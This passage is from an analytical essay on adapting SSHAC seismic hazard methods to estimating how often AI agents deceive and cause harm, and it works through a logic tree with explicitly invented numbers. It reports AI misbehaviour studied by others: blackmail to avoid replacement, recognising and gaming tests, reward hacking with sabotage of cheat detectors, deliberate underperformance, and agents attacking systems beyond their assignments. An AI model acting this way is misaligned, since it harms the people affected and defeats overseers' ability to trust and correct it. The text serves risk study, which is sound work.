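A reactor owner pays for a hazard study because a regulator will judge it. As of late 2026, no regulator appears to require a SSHAC-type study of AI or to be obliged to accept or reject one. The European Union comes closest. Its code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks, but according to Jackson and colleagues, it does not define the term.

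A developer could commission the study itself and would have the easiest access to the data. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, with outsiders free to challenge them. But a developer that commissioned the study would choose the project manager and, indirectly, the review panel, as a sponsor does in seismic studies. That would be hard to defend when the developer also decides whether to release the system.

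International bodies would have more legitimacy but less access. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international review of AI safety. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, his advisory panel includes 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed an expert committee and an advisory council of 40 member states. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that August. Jackson and colleagues warn that governments have put political pressure on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that a similar body for AI would face pressure from developers too.

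A government testing institute such as AISI would probably be the most workable sponsor, with the European Commission's AI Office involved from the project plan onward. The institute has technical staff and some access to unreleased models. If the AI Office agreed in advance what it would accept as a state-of-the-art method, developers would have a reason to cooperate.

### What belongs in the database

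The database manager would collect training descriptions, test transcripts, logs from ordinary use and incident reports, each tied to a particular version of the system. Jackson and colleagues found wide agreement that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can show that a model has an ability but not how often someone will use it. Companies may also publicise successes and leave out failures. Workshop participants suggested an independent body to collect reports, like the NASA system set up because airlines hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators.

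An AI study has the advantage of more observations than an earthquake study, because an agent may perform millions of tasks in the thousands of years between episodes of strong shaking at a reactor site. If an event has probability p per task, an analyst needs to review about 3/p independent tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an agent that deceives someone once per million tasks, that is about three million tasks, or thirty million if reviewers recognise only a tenth of the deceptions. The calculation fails if the agent deceives people only when it can avoid the reviewers altogether.

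Most of the published evidence comes from staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a version that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

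Those rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed model will blackmail anyone, because the researchers had closed off most of the alternatives. But they show that models can choose harmful actions without being told to. The comparison between 55.1% and 6.5% suggests that tests may understate the risk if models recognise them. However, the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning the belief at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

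In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. The researchers asked the question outright, so the scores don't show whether a deployed model would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

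OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against covert actions (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behavior. The improvement could therefore be smaller in ordinary use than in the tests.

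Two other experiments concern how lessons from training generalize. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI rule over humans. Models trained on the same code did not do this when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the code alone does not explain the misalignment. The researchers built the training data for the experiment, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often any product would give such answers.

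MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of attempts it also tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in all agent tasks. This suggests that a deployed coding agent's good behavior in chat is weak evidence that it will behave well in agent tasks. But the researchers had chosen environments where they knew a model could cheat, and had told it how.

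*GPT-6 Astra Ran Simulated Supply-Chain Attacks in UK Government Tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a newer AISI test in which an agent exceeded its instructions. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. In a simulation, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, so the rate does not apply directly to the public version.

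### Incidents outside the simulation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude Models Breached 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, 2026).

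These incidents show that agents can cause real damage outside a test environment. They are better evidence of misgeneralization than of deception, since attacking a real company to get a test score is close to competently pursuing the wrong goal. Even that reading can be challenged, because the tests called for hacking and people had set some of them up badly. None of the incidents shows how often an ordinary coding agent working for a customer would fail in this way.

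The 700 agents communicated with each other, so they were not independent and should count as one incident, just as an earthquake recorded at many stations counts as one earthquake. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. If OpenAI will supply the number of similar tests that ended without an attack, a resource expert could reduce this danger by presenting that number alongside the Hugging Face attack at the first workshop.

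### A study that outlives its subject

The Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States took more than two years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. A two-year study of Opus 4, begun at its release, would have ended in May 2027, long after most customers had switched to other models.

A Level 2 study would be faster than a higher-level one and might finish in months, but its experts would not debate each other in workshops. It is therefore better suited to questions with plenty of data, such as how often a monitor detects a planted violation, than to questions about which goals training tends to produce.

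An AI sponsor could pay for one Level 3 study of a family of systems with similar training, much as eastern US reactor owners share a regional model. The study would cover how training affects deception and how well monitoring works, and a Level 2 team would then adapt it to each new model. This would avoid repeating the most contentious work every few months, but it would fail if a developer changed its training so much that the systems no longer had much in common.

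The project plan should state what would reopen the study. Participants in the 2026 workshop generally preferred reopening a study in response to new evidence rather than on a fixed schedule. Their examples included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a central assumption. They also wanted modellers to list the assumptions behind each input so that someone could check them as evidence arrived.

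Some triggers can be numerical. Suppose the 95th percentile of the study's distribution is 10 deceptions per million tasks. If that frequency were right, reviewers who checked a million independent tasks would find 17 or more deceptions only about 3% of the time. The plan could require the evaluators to reconvene if the count reached 17. An outside body should do the counting, because a developer would have an incentive to keep the count below 17 by classifying deceptions as errors. A trigger like this responds only to deceptions that someone has caught. If every new model sets one off, the evaluators may never finish.

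### Panels simulated by language models

The fastest remedy is to replace some of the human experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. They had language models play experts with different backgrounds, gave them anonymous feedback and let them revise their estimates. Such a panel is cheap enough to rerun whenever new evidence arrives.

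Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with known results. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. The simulated experts' plausible ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

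This weakness is serious because getting the range right matters most in a SSHAC study. Simulated experts also add little real diversity. In one exercise, different characters played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 after feedback. The same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points initially and 4.4 after feedback. Five characters played by one model may therefore be closer to one expert than to five.

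The simulated panels' estimates were fairly close to those of human panels. In Murray, Papadatos and colleagues' *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two human panels had estimated how likely a criminal using an AI model would be to develop malware. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. The simulated panels differed more from the human ones on the number of attackers and on distant forecasts. For the rise in sea level from melting ice by 2050 under strong warming, their medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120.

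None of this tests whether a language model can estimate how often language models deceive. Nobody knows the true rates, so estimates can't be checked against known values, as they could be with the hidden benchmark scores. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using models to assess systems built in the same way is circular. If models do tend to conceal their behavior, evaluators should be especially reluctant to rely on their estimates of that tendency.

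Simulated panels could still help prepare the questions. In a ransomware exercise, human experts estimated the ransom if the victim paid, but most of the simulated experts started by multiplying an average payment of $550,000 by a 30% chance of payment. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the written reasoning and reworded the question, which brought the simulated answers much closer to the human ones. The experts in the Peach Bottom study had also interpreted one question in two ways, and a trial run like this might have revealed the ambiguity before they met.

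### What SSHAC would add to existing AI risk models

Murray and colleagues model the risk from cyberattacks using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected loss is $40 million a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $120 million.

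To estimate such changes, experts look at a series of benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine an AI system that can do it but nothing harder, and give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They answer alone, discuss the results, and then revise. A computer draws repeatedly from the experts' distributions, weighting each expert equally, to produce a distribution for the loss. One model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

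A SSHAC-type study could borrow the benchmark series. When a new model appears, analysts can estimate its risk from its score without reconvening the experts. This works for deception only if some measurable ability predicts it, and a model that recognises tests may score badly on purpose. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such underperformance would affect all their models at once and could outweigh every other uncertainty. They note that loss of control, unlike cybercrime, has no baseline without AI from which to measure an increase.

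The SSHAC process would treat both the structure of the model and its numbers as uncertain, whereas an IDEA panel estimates the numbers in a structure that the analysts have already chosen. A fixed structure is reasonable for ransomware, where investigators know the usual steps. It is less suitable for deception, because researchers disagree about whether deception requires a long-term goal. SSHAC evaluators could give each defensible account of deception its own branch in a logic tree.

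The structure also determines how the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the experts think each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the four uncertainties are independent, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If a single underlying ability determines whether all four chances are high or low, the average is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. Murray and colleagues preserve some of this dependence by drawing all the numbers in each run from the same expert, but they leave out other links, such as the one between the chance of success and the number of attackers. A reviewer who followed the study from the project plan onward could object to such a simplification before the experts spent a month on the numbers.

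These additions are less certain to make the estimates more accurate. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask whether combining expert judgments justifies the confidence people gain from it. In a small check, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities that they gave a cybersecurity expert to review, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. A SSHAC sponsor could plant similar errors in a draft logic tree, with the project manager's knowledge, to test whether the review panel catches them.

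## A worked logic tree for deceptive AI behavior

The study outlined above would count deceptions and leave harm to a second model. This example uses a small logic tree that includes harm, which makes it easier to see how disagreements about separate steps combine. The tree covers one newly trained coding agent during its first twelve months of use. The evaluators want to estimate the probability that the agent causes serious harm, defined here as at least $1 billion in damage, by deceiving its developers or users.

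Every probability, weight and dollar amount in the example is invented. The harm requires three steps. For each step, the tree has a higher value from researchers concerned about AI and a lower value from sceptics.

| Step | Higher value (invented) | Lower value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: training gives the agent a lasting goal that its developers did not intend | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Deception: an agent with such a goal deceives people to protect it | 0.5 | 0.05 |
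| Safeguards: monitoring and other safeguards fail to prevent serious harm from an agent that has the goal and deceives | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Each value has an invented weight of 0.5. A value of 0.3 on the goal step means that if developers repeated the training many times from different random starting points, about 30% of the agents would develop a lasting unintended goal. That variation between training runs is aleatory. The weights express epistemic uncertainty about whether the right frequency is 0.3 or 0.01.

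Multiplying the values along each path gives eight results.

| Goal | Deception | Safeguards | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.45% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.45% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.045% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0015% |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 3,000, although the two camps differ by at most a factor of 30 on any single step. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, each path has a weight of one eighth and the mean is about 0.70%. Multiplying the average values of the three steps, 0.155 × 0.275 × 0.165, gives the same answer. As in the seismic trees, the highest path contributes most of the mean.

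### When one camp is right about everything

If the steps are independent, the concerned camp can be right about goals while the sceptics are right about safeguards. If instead whichever camp is right about one step is right about all three, only the top and bottom paths remain, each with a weight of one half. The mean is then (4.5% + 0.0015%) / 2, or about 2.25%. This is more than three times the independent figure, even though the values and weights at each step are unchanged.

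For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when the two probabilities tend to be high together. If the probabilities for the goal and deception steps are independent, their product averages 0.155 × 0.275, or 0.043. If they are either both high or both low, with equal weight, it averages (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.05) / 2, or 0.075.

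The difference can change a decision. Suppose the developer could prevent a $1 billion loss by spending $10 million on stronger monitoring. If the steps are independent, the expected loss is $7.0 million, so the monitoring costs more than it saves. If one camp is right about every step, the expected loss is $22.5 million, more than twice the cost of the monitoring.

Nuclear engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two valves of the same kind, at least one of which must open. Analysts estimate both failure probabilities from the same data, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too. Each valve's mean failure probability is 0.0015. An analyst who treats the two estimates as independent squares this and gets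 about 2.3 in a million for a double failure, but the correct mean is 6.0 in a million. Assuming independence also understates the variance by a factor of about 50. The remedy is to draw one failure probability in each run of the simulation and use it for both valves.

Analysts can also make this mistake before the final calculation. Drouin and colleagues warn that a team that ignores the correlation may drop the wrong accident scenarios when it discards those below some cut-off to save computing time. With a cut-off of 1%, an AI team would discard the scenario in this tree at 0.70% and keep it at 2.25%.

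The engineers know why their valve estimates are correlated. The reason is less clear for AI researchers, who may hold a whole worldview that shapes their answers at every step. Ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gave separate probabilities for three of his later steps. Those who thought it harder to build systems that don't seek power also tended to think that power-seeking systems, once they had caused great damage, would go on to disempower humanity (a correlation of about 0.8). The correlation between their answers on difficulty and on whether the systems would cause great damage in the first place is only about 0.2, but it rises to about 0.6 without one reviewer, who gave 80% for difficulty and 10% for great damage. Ten people are too few to establish how coherent these worldviews are, but the answers don't look independent.

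People's answers about different steps can also be correlated when the facts are not. A researcher might give high probabilities at every step because she distrusts technology companies. If an experiment later proved her right about goals, that would be little evidence about whether monitoring works. She would deserve more trust on the safeguard step only if one cause affected both steps. Capability could be such a cause, since an agent that is better at planning may be both more likely to deceive and better at evading a monitor.

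The link could also run the other way. If unintended goals were common, developers might discover them in early, harmless models and build better safeguards. An evaluator convinced by this could pair the higher values for goals and deception with the lower value for safeguards, and vice versa.

The evaluators can represent a case between full independence and full agreement by adding a branch at the start of the tree for whether the concerned camp or the sceptics have the right general picture. In the "partly linked" row below, these two options have equal weight. Each higher value has a weight of 0.8 if the concerned camp is right and 0.2 if the sceptics are, so its overall weight is still 0.5.

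| How the steps depend on each other | Mean probability of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Safeguards are better where goals and deception are worse | 0.23% |
| Independent | 0.70% |
| Partly linked | 1.26% |
| One camp is right about everything | 2.25% |

The largest mean is nearly ten times the smallest, so the evaluators would have to justify the links as carefully as the weights. At the second workshop, they could ask each proponent, "If you learned that unintended goals were rare, would you change your answer about safeguards, and why?"

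They could also use fewer steps. In their cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. They also avoid splitting a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than letting experts consider every possibility at once. A single question about harm from deception would remove the problem of linking three answers. But each expert would then work out the links privately, and reviewers could no longer see whether the camps disagree about goals or about monitoring.

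### An experiment on the goal step

When the steps are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. A step with two equally weighted values has a variance of (½ ln r)², where r is the ratio between the values. The ratio is 30 for the goal step and 10 for each of the others, so the goal step supplies about 52% of the total variance and the others about 24% each. One standard deviation of the result is a factor of 10.5. Research that settled the goal step would lower this to 5.1, while settling either of the other steps would lower it only to 7.8.

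To shift the weights on the goal step, researchers could train ten agents with the developer's normal method, each from a different random starting point and with varied training tasks. They would then put each agent in situations not included in its training, where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions. A goal would count as lasting if the agent pursued it across unrelated tasks and kept it through a further round of ordinary training.

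If 30% of agents end up with an unintended goal, the chance that none of the ten has one is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If 1% do, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Bayes' theorem turns these likelihoods into new weights. The table is based on the assumptions that the steps are independent and that the tests never miss an unintended goal.

| Agents with a lasting unintended goal | New weight on 0.3 | New mean for the tree |
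|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.09% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.80% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.98 | 1.34% |

A single positive result would hardly change the weights, because it is fairly likely under both camps' values. Zero or two positive results would nearly settle the choice between these two values.

The tests might miss goals, particularly if an agent recognises a test and hides its goals. If the tests detect only one unintended goal in five, finding none lowers the weight on 0.3 only to 0.35. The researchers could measure the detection rate by training known goals into some extra agents and checking how many of these goals testers find without knowing which agents have them. Even then, planted goals may be easier to detect than goals that arise by themselves.

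Cost would probably limit the experiment to small agents, so both sceptics and concerned researchers could doubt that the results apply to larger ones. The published training experiments do not give the frequency, because the researchers chose conditions in which they expected problems.

The experiment would be more informative if the steps were linked, meaning that one camp is right about all of them. A result of zero out of ten would then lower the mean from 2.25% to about 0.14%, a factor of 16, compared with a factor of 8 if the steps were independent. The drop is larger because evidence against the concerned camp's view of goals would also count against its views of deception and safeguards. An evaluator should accept the larger drop only if there is a good reason to believe the steps are linked.

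### Are the branches exclusive and complete?

Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether the branches of a seismic logic tree can, in practice, exclude one another and cover every possibility. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that failing these conditions prevents analysts from treating weights as probabilities only if they take a branch to be the "true" model. In his view, they can instead treat a weight as the probability that a model is the one they should use.

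The branches of the AI tree are more clearly mutually exclusive than those of many seismic trees, because the long-run frequency of unintended goals under one training method can't be both 0.3 and 0.01. But the two values don't cover every possibility, since the frequency could also be 0.05, 0.8 or 0.0001. The positions of the two camps are a poor guide to the range, because people who join a public argument may cluster around a few well-known numbers.

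Adding branches to fill the gaps can move the tree's mean in either direction. If the evaluators give half the weight on the goal step to a middle value of 0.05 and a quarter each to 0.3 and 0.01, the mean with independent steps falls from 0.70% to 0.47%. If they instead move a weight of 0.1 from the 0.3 branch to a new branch at 0.8, the mean rises to 0.93%. A real study would therefore need more than two values.

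People can also easily mistake the mean of a tree for something observable. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, explain this with two boys who own biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads 30% and 40% of the time, and Tom's three land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy and then one of his coins at random before every throw, heads will come up 54% of the time. But if the boys throw the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency will be that coin's, and none of the coins lands heads 54% of the time.

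A logic tree resembles the unknown coin. If developers trained a thousand agents with the same method, the top path implies about 45 cases of serious harm and the bottom path almost certainly none. The mean implies seven, which matches none of the eight paths. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that analysts should treat a tree's results as a sample of possible answers and use them to estimate the whole distribution. They also warn that someone who tests only the mean against observations may reject a reliable model. The mean is still the right figure for the developer's $10 million decision if the weights are sound.

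### Routes to harm outside the tree

The tree covers only one of several routes to serious harm. An agent with an unintended goal might cause a disaster without deceiving anyone, for instance by openly deleting data it didn't need to delete for its task. An agent without any lasting goal might lie in a particular situation, such as when it has failed a test and would be rewarded for a false report. A criminal might tell a well-behaved agent to deceive its owner.

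The evaluators could give some of these routes their own branches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that has an unintended goal but doesn't deceive has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. With the average values for the other steps, this route adds 0.155 × 0.725 × 0.02, or 0.22%. Suppose also that 10% of the agents without a lasting goal sometimes lie about their work, and that 2% of those cause serious harm. This adds 0.845 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.17%. The total rises from 0.70% to about 1.1%. The question must also change, because the first route involves no deception.

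Omissions matter most for low estimates. If all the missing routes together add 0.01 percentage points to every path, the top path barely changes, but the bottom one rises from 0.0015% to 0.0115%, almost eight times as high. The ratio between the two falls from 3,000 to about 390. To defend 0.0015% as the total risk from the agent, a sceptic has to show that every route outside the tree is even less likely, which doesn't follow from the three small numbers in the tree.

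Murray and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a risk into narrower steps will always miss some possibilities. An expert who estimates a whole outcome may account for those possibilities without naming them. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also imagine different mechanisms, so that their combined estimates correspond to no coherent sequence of events. In this tree, one evaluator might picture an agent that hides a single shortcut, while another pictures an agent that plans for months.

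Drouin and colleagues distinguish omissions that analysts know about from those that nobody has recognised. For a known omission, analysts can extend the model or calculate a deliberately high bound to show that the omission doesn't matter. Regulators handle unknown omissions through safety margins. A bounding calculation would be difficult for AI because it needs a defensible upper limit, and an agent may find routes that its designers never considered. A regulator could still require a margin, such as a mean risk no more than a tenth of the highest acceptable level.

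A systematic search can at least reveal some omissions that assessors had not noticed. Wisakanto and colleagues propose that assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and affordances (the actions and tools available to it) and ask what harm could follow from each. For the coding agent, assessors would consider what it could do with permission to edit code, access to passwords and the ability to contact other agents. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend tracing risks forward from the system and backward from the harm. Assessors who started from a billion-dollar loss might think of a faulty update to widely used software, which requires no deception.

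### Whether evaluators could exclude a camp's value

The SSHAC rules let evaluators remove a value they don't find credible if they give their reasons in writing. On the goal step, a sceptical evaluator might want to remove 0.3 because it rests on theory and staged tests. A concerned evaluator might want to remove 0.01 because AI agents have already done damage while pursuing goals nobody gave them.

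If the steps are independent, removing 0.01 about doubles the mean, from 0.70% to 1.36%, while removing 0.3 lowers it to 0.045%, a factor of more than 15. A review panel should therefore examine the argument for removing 0.3 most closely, without presuming that 0.3 is right.

On present evidence, neither reason justifies excluding either value. Theory and staged tests don't show how often ordinary training produces lasting unintended goals, so they can't rule out a frequency of 30% of runs. The incidents prove that agents can pursue the wrong goal, but they don't show whether the goal lasted, and they could occur even if the frequency were 1%. An evaluator would need something like the ten-agent experiment, with a measured detection rate, to remove either value.

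The evaluators can keep both values without weighting them equally. The weight of 0.5 in this example is only a placeholder for an undecided team. If evaluators choose equal weights because there are two camps, the result will depend on how the public debate happened to split, and a third camp could change it without any new evidence.

Earthquake evaluators have more evidence for these choices because they can compare a ground-motion model with recordings, as Livermore's critics did with AE5's model. Even this partial check can show that a model deserves less weight.

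The value 0.3 implies nothing else that evaluators could check. To get closer to the seismic case, proponents would have to replace the bare numbers with accounts of how training works. The dispute over scheming already suggests two. Training may favour simple goals, or it may favour whatever produces the rewarded behavior most directly. When the intended goal is complicated, the first account predicts that agents will often adopt a simple substitute, even if they then have to work out how to earn the reward, while the second predicts that this will be rare. Evaluators could test both predictions on small models and use the results to weight the accounts, each of which would then supply a frequency for the goal step.

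AI researchers can run experiments on the systems they study, whereas seismologists can't produce a large earthquake to test a model. But AI systems keep changing, which makes the results harder to combine. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that a meaningful test requires a set of events that analysts can treat as interchangeable, such as shaking above a certain level at one site in successive periods. Successive AI systems differ in size, data and training method, so it is much less clear that their results belong in the same set.

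### Reporting belief and plausibility

All these calculations require evaluators to divide all their weight between the available values, even when they know very little. Lohn recommends an alternative that lets them leave some of the weight uncommitted. His example is a die with one side showing a star, two blank sides and three unknown sides. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which he calls the belief. The three unknown sides could also have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, which is the plausibility. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

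An evaluator expresses a judgment about an outcome as three numbers that add up to 1: the weight of evidence for the outcome, the weight against it, and ignorance. Belief is the weight for the outcome, and plausibility is that weight plus ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the weight for the outcome by the total weight for and against it.

The tree's average for the goal step is 15.5%. An evaluator with complete evidence would report 0.155 for, 0.845 against and no ignorance, making belief and plausibility both 15.5%. An evaluator who had seen almost no relevant evidence might report 0.0155 for, 0.0845 against and 0.9 for ignorance. Belief would then be 1.6% and plausibility 91.6%, but the probability would still be 15.5%, so the probability alone doesn't show how much evidence the evaluator had.

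The method can also change how the two camps' disagreement looks. Lohn points out that groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same belief. On the goal step, the sceptics might report 0.005 for, 0.495 against and 0.5 as ignorance, which gives their 1%. The concerned camp might report 0.005 for, 0.012 against and 0.983 as ignorance, which gives about 30%. The camps would then agree on the strength of the case for unintended goals but disagree about how much evidence there is against them, and a facilitator could ask the sceptics to present that evidence. Researchers have not asked the real camps whether they think this way.

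Suppose the evaluators combine the camps' estimates by treating each camp as 50% reliable and assigning the other half of its weight to ignorance. The concerned camp's 0.3 becomes 0.15 in favour, 0.35 against and 0.5 for ignorance. The sceptics' 0.01 becomes 0.005, 0.495 and 0.5. The table applies the three combination rules that Lohn describes.

| Rule | Treatment of the two reports | Belief | Plausibility |
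|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | Multiplies them, discards contradictions and scales up the rest | 8.5% | 35.5% |
| Yager's | Multiplies them and counts contradictions as ignorance | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Logarithmic pooling | Takes the geometric mean of each number and rescales | 2.9% | 55.9% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that each camp brings independent evidence. In a SSHAC study, everyone uses the same database, so logarithmic pooling fits better. The wrong rule can produce strange results. If neither camp reports any ignorance, Dempster's rule combines 30% and 1% into 0.4%, lower than either, because it treats two estimates below 50% as separate evidence against the outcome. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He adds that the numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with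 probability.

A decision-maker can see from a belief of 2.9% and a plausibility of 55.9% that the evidence for unintended goals is weak, and so is the evidence against them. This could support a rule that a developer may release an agent only after bringing the plausibility below some limit. The developer would then have to produce evidence that the agent is safe, because a lack of evidence that it is dangerous would not be enough.

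But the developer deciding on the $10 million monitoring system no longer has a single expected loss. Multiplying belief and plausibility by the average values for the other two steps gives a chance of serious harm between about 0.13% and 2.5%, or an expected loss between $1.3 million and $25 million. Even this range is rough, since Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always valid bounds on a probability when experts conflict. The monitoring would cost far more than it saves at the low end of the range, and less than half of what it saves at the high end, so the developer needs another rule for how cautious to be. The logic tree does give a single expected loss, $7.0 million, but that figure is based partly on weights of 0.5 that the evaluators could not justify.

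Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions: how strong is the evidence for an outcome, and how strong is the evidence against it? In a SSHAC study, the team could write both answers beside each branch of the tree, so that readers could tell a weight of 0.5 based on balanced evidence from one based on almost no evidence.
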